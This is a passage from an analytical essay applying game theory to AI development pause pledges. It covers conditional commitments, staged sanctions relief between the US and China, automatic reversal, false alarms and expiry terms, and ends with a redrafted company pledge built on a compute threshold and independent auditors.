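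The theorem also doesn't predict that players will choose the joint pause. A joint race, worth 1 to each, is an equilibrium too. Another is a lottery between a joint pause and a pause by the rival alone, with average payoffs of 3.5 to the pledger and 1.5 to the rival. The rival might accept these terms if the alternative were a race, but it would have good reason to hold out for better ones.

The most useful lesson for a drafter is to make a pledge depend on what a rival has signed rather than on what the rival does. If two developers each promise to match the other's action, they keep their promises whether both stop or both continue, so each may wait for the other to stop. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid both problems by making each commitment depend on the other commitment. In their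 example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both spouses do so, the lawyers cooperate without waiting to see what the other does.

Later work relaxes the assumption that players know everything about one another. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers players with private information, but requires that nobody gain by misrepresenting it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* also lets players reveal information conditionally, much as two developers might agree to open their training records only to each other. It warns that these devices are still abstract.

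### Staged relief, automatic reversal and expiry dates

Suppose the United States offers China relief worth 5 over five periods in return for a pause, and China could gain 2 by breaking the deal at any time. What matters is how much relief China would lose by breaking it. The US pays each instalment at the end of a period, after checking compliance:

| When China breaks the deal | Relief lost if all paid at signing | Relief lost with five equal instalments | Relief lost with four instalments of 0.5 and a last one of 3 |
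|---|---|---|---|
| Start of period 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Start of period 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Start of period 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If the US pays everything at signing, China can then break the deal without losing any payment. With equal instalments, China would do best to collect four of them and then break the deal. Holding back a large final instalment solves this, but gives the US a reason not to pay once China has done its part. China would expect this and ask for the money earlier, or want a third party to hold it.

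If the US grants relief by renting out computing power instead of selling chips, China keeps less after a breach because the US can end access at any time. However, a country that wants to be independent may value rented computing power much less than chips it owns.

Under *automatic reversal*, relief ends after a confirmed breach unless the parties agree to continue it. This gives the US less chance to hesitate, for example because a company wants to keep selling. Ending relief quickly is valuable during a long pause, because chips accumulate even while model development is paused. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly starts racing at the beginning of a pause needs 12 months to catch the leader, but one that starts after a year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. As the catch-up time shrinks, the parties need more monitoring, and 18.9 months into the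 pause they need more than either would pay for.

A one-month delay in responding brings that date forward to 14.8 months, and a two-month delay to 10.9. An automatic response that saved a month of deliberation could therefore keep the pause workable for about four months longer. These dates depend on invented payoffs and costs, but the direction is plausible. It would also help if both sides promised to do the same safety research and inspectors checked it. This moves Gan's date to 25.5 months because the pause becomes safer and so worth more. A limit on chip holdings would help too, by slowing the growth that shrinks the window.

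Automatic reversal makes false alarms more harmful. With a 10 percent false-alarm rate per review, four reviews a year would wrongly cancel relief at least once in 34 percent of years. If reversal required two evaluators to find a breach independently, the false-alarm rate would fall to 1 percent per review and the yearly figure to 4 percent. The chance of detecting a real breach would fall from 90 to 81 percent. The difference between the detection and false-alarm rates, which determines whether matching works in the running example, would remain 80 percentage points.

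Automating the loss of chips or money is safer than automating a return to training. If a joint race is the worst outcome for everyone, a rule that restarts training may deter a rival, but a false alarm would start that race. A pledge can permit training to resume after a breach without requiring it.

An expiry date limits how long a rival can benefit from undetected cheating. A leader that restarts on schedule stays ahead if the remaining pause is shorter than the time the rival needs to catch up. In Gan's example, a six-month term is short enough until shortly before the end of the second year. But renewing the term without checking compliance would give a cheating rival another six months, so each renewal should require fresh evidence.

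The disadvantage is that companies are tempted to defect in the final period, when they have no future cooperation to lose. Giving collapsed in the last rounds of Reischmann's experiment, for example. Renewable terms help because nobody knows which term will be the last, although a company that has privately decided not to renew faces the same temptation.

### Redrafting a pledge

A company might promise, "We will pause if all competitors pause, until one catches up." Nearly every term of this cooperative-sounding pledge gives somebody a reason to behave badly.

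The condition "if all competitors pause" lets every company wait for the others. A company could instead promise to pause once every competitor on a list has signed the same pledge and an auditor has confirmed the signatures. This removes the advantage of waiting for others to stop first. It also avoids announcing a start date months ahead, which would encourage companies to rush before it.

The pledge could also define "pause" as carrying out no training run above N operations, where N is the size of the largest run that any listed company completed before anyone proposed the pledge. Racing after the proposal can't raise N. A laggard can still train up to N, so the pause no longer locks it into second place. If this raises the value of joint restraint from 0.5 to 1.5 for the laggard in the earlier example, its incentive gap under a matching pledge falls from +0.5 to −0.5.

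If a company commits to pause only if all its competitors sign on, every competitor has a veto, including those far behind. The company could instead require at least four of five listed companies to sign, and allow the fifth to stay out only if its best model is more than a year behind the leader's. A company that far behind then can't demand concessions by refusing to sign. Companies near the frontier keep their veto, because a pause without them would achieve little.

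"Until one catches up" is the worst term, because a competitor that cheats faces no response until it has caught up. In the running example, a competitor that cheats and takes 12 months of an 18-month pause to catch up gets an average payoff of 3, which is no worse than complying. If the others could respond after three months, its average would fall to 1.5. The pledge should therefore let them respond when a company exceeds N, whether or not it has caught up. The pause would also no longer end when an honest follower catches up by training up to N, so the leader and follower could hold back together, as in the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

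The pledger's response to a breach should be limited to training runs no larger than the violator's. This makes a small breach less likely to set off a full race and gives the pledger less to gain from a false accusation. Requiring two evaluators to confirm the breach also makes a false accusation harder.

Finally, the pledge needs an end date. A six-month term, renewable only if the auditor has had full access, means that a company can't keep benefiting from the others' restraint while shutting the auditor out. With these changes, the pledge becomes:

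> We will not carry out any training run above N operations once the auditor confirms that at least four of the five listed companies have signed this pledge, and that any company that has not signed is more than a year behind the leader. N is the size of the largest run that a listed company completed before this pledge was first proposed. If the auditor and a second evaluator independently find that a listed company has since exceeded N, we may carry out runs up to the size of that company's run. This pledge lasts six months and renews for another six only if the auditor has had full access to every signatory and has found no unresolved breach.

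This longer version still has problems. A company near the frontier can delay signing until it has finished a run larger than N. A company slightly less than a year behind has a reason to look weaker than it is, since it can race without signing until the evaluators catch it exceeding N. That could take a while, because the evaluators would have less access to a company that hadn't signed.

Better training methods would let signatories build increasingly dangerous models without exceeding N. The signatories could lower N at each renewal, but that would favor the company with the most efficient methods, and the others would object. The auditor also needs access that Chinese developers may refuse, and American companies that sign the same text would give antitrust plaintiffs clearer evidence of an agreement.

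If a rival would still rather race, the new wording also gives it no reason to sign. Giving it one would take staged relief or a penalty, and a company acting alone may not be able to provide either.
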